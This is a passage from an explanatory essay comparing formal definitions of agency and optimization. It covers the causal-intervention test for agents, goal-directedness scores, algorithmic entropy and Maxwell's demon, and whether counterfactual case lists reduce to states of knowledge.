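*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a more demanding test, defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

Their mouse also chooses between left and right, but on ice. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. If we change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four, choosing left becomes better, with a chance of 0.70. A mouse that pursues the cheese will switch to the left once it has learned about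 the change, for example by trying repeatedly, while a mouse that always chooses right will continue to do so.

Further experiments can show what the mouse is after. Suppose we make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If it then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues reach the unexpected conclusion that a thermostat is not an agent under this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. For the same reason, most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, are not agents once training ends,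 but the training process is an agent.

The fully informed predictor could run all these experiments in its model of the world, but it would have to decide whether to include the designers and how long to let a system learn. An airport driver whose steering had been reversed would make several wrong turns before adapting, so a test that ended at the first junction would fail to detect the driver's agency.

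Kenton and colleagues also assume a division between ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position, and "mechanism" variables, which set the rules connecting them, such as how slippery the ice is. They prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly if, among other assumptions, agents respond optimally to every change of rule and experimenters can set each rule as they like. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* objects that nothing determines which variables are mechanisms. One can draw essentially the same causal model with or without them, and the procedure finds an agent in only one version. (MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers.) Goal-directedness avoids this problem, but it depends only on how a system behaves in the situations that system actually meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start leads them into different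 situations.

### The shortest description of a state

The remaining approach uses the algorithmic entropy of a single state, so it doesn't compare cases. Algorithmic entropy is, roughly, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the state. It is low for a computer memory containing a million zeros, because a very short program can print them. It is almost certainly high for a million coin tosses, which are unlikely to have a description much shorter than the full list.

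Ebtekar and Hutter (2023), in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, use a version proposed by the computer scientist Péter Gács:

*S*(*x*) = *K*(*x*) + log₂ π(*x*)

Here *x* is a cell, meaning a group of exact states that we don't distinguish. *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that identifies the cell on a fixed computer, and π(*x*) is the cell's volume. If all the cells have the same volume, we can ignore the second term. The predictor knows the contents of both memories, so entropy relative to its knowledge is zero for each. But the algorithmic entropy is still close to zero for one memory and close to a million bits for the other.

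Daniel C argues that optimization needs an objective measure like this. He considers Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that operates a small door so that all the molecules of a gas collect on one side. Each molecule could have started on either side, and under reversible laws something must still record which. Here the record is in the demon's memory, so the demon can sort only as many molecules as it has room to record. If entropy depends on an onlooker's credences, the demon's remaining capacity seems to change whenever the onlooker learns something about its memory, which is absurd. Algorithmic entropy avoids this problem. A short program can clear the memory if it is full of binary digits of π, whether or not any onlooker recognises them, but no program can help if it is full of coin toss results.

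Daniel C lists three ways to reduce the entropy of one part of the world without reducing the total. The optimizer can release heat into the surroundings, store a record in its memory, or use information it already has. Suppose the demon's memory already contains a copy of a 1,000-bit arrangement of gas molecules, so that describing the gas and the memory together takes about 1,000 bits rather than 2,000. The demon can use its copy to move every molecule to the right, and the total is still about 1,000 bits, all in its memory. By the same reasoning, when the wheel's controller cancels a jolt in a reversible world, a record of the jolt must remain somewhere.

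He treats the onlooker's knowledge the same way. Someone who learns what is in the demon's memory has a copy in their own brain, and could use it to help the demon clear that memory. Knowledge is then a physical relation between a brain and the thing it knows about, and the predictor can calculate it like any other physical fact. This is an attractive answer to the worry about observers because it makes an observer's information part of the world being measured.

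However, this measure shows only what it takes to tidy a system and how much further the system can be tidied, not whether a goal has been reached. Suppose a locksmith changes a long combination lock from all zeros to a code the owner chose by tossing coins. This puts the lock in exactly the state the owner wanted, but it raises the lock's algorithmic entropy.

It also depends on the choice of computer. Ebtekar and Hutter imagine two computers so different that each would need a program of 12 gibibytes, or about 100 billion bits, to imitate the other. Even then, the entropies calculated for any system using the two computers would differ by no more than 10⁻¹² joules per kelvin. That difference is negligible for objects large enough to see, but not for a score like the airport driver's 11 bits. Ebtekar and Hutter suspect that the laws of nature may determine which descriptions count as simple,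 because a real computer's working part must be small and can't have endless data built into it. They leave a rigorous argument for later work.

The theory also requires a choice of cells. Reversible laws keep the entropy almost constant if the cells are too fine, while cells that are too coarse can't represent things like the demon's memory. The theory works when the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present cell, but nobody yet has a general account of which real systems have such cells. With suitable cells, Ebtekar and Hutter prove a version of the second law of thermodynamics for individual states. The chance that the total entropy falls by *s* bits or more is at most about 2⁻ˢ, apart from a constant.

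Probabilities haven't disappeared completely, either. Ebtekar and Hutter note that their formula is the usual one for the entropy of a single state, with that state's probability replaced by 2 to the power −*K*(*x*). *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (Baez and Stay, 2010) treats algorithmic entropy as a special case of the entropy of statistical mechanics, with computer programs in place of the exact states of a gas. We don't have to decide how probable each state is, but only because the choice of computer already gives every state a weight.

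### Is a list of cases just a state of knowledge?

A sceptic could object that the counterfactuals in the other definitions also just describe ignorance, because a weighted list of cases is mathematically the same as somebody's credences. For example, putting the cheese on each side half the time produces the same numbers as the beliefs of a person who hasn't looked.

However, learning where the cheese is changes the person's credences but not the list. A false belief also affects the two differently. If the person wrongly believes that the mouse always goes left, a score based on their credences will accurately reflect that belief. But if they are trying to work out what the mouse would do in each position, their answer is wrong, and the predictor could correct it.

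Some comparisons don't need weights. If one driver reaches the airport in every traffic condition where another does, and in some others too, the first is at least as reliable however we weight the conditions. We need weights only when each succeeds in some conditions where the other fails, as with the ball and the robot. Even then, frequencies can supply them. For a thermostat, we could use the town's weather records, though someone would still have to decide whether to use the whole year or only the winter.

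How the wheel would respond to the other seven jolts doesn't depend on our ignorance, though we may well ask only because we don't know which jolt will come next. The sceptic might then ask why a predictor that knows which jolt the wheel received should care about the others. But an engineer who knows exactly how a bridge collapsed still has to work out whether a thicker beam would have held.

So choosing a list of cases differs in kind from choosing a state of knowledge, but it is still a choice that can change how a system is classified. A thermostat in a heated room is an optimizing system by Flint's definition but not an agent by Kenton and colleagues'. Supporters of the two definitions can agree about what the thermostat would do on a colder night or if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but they differ over which of those cases should count.
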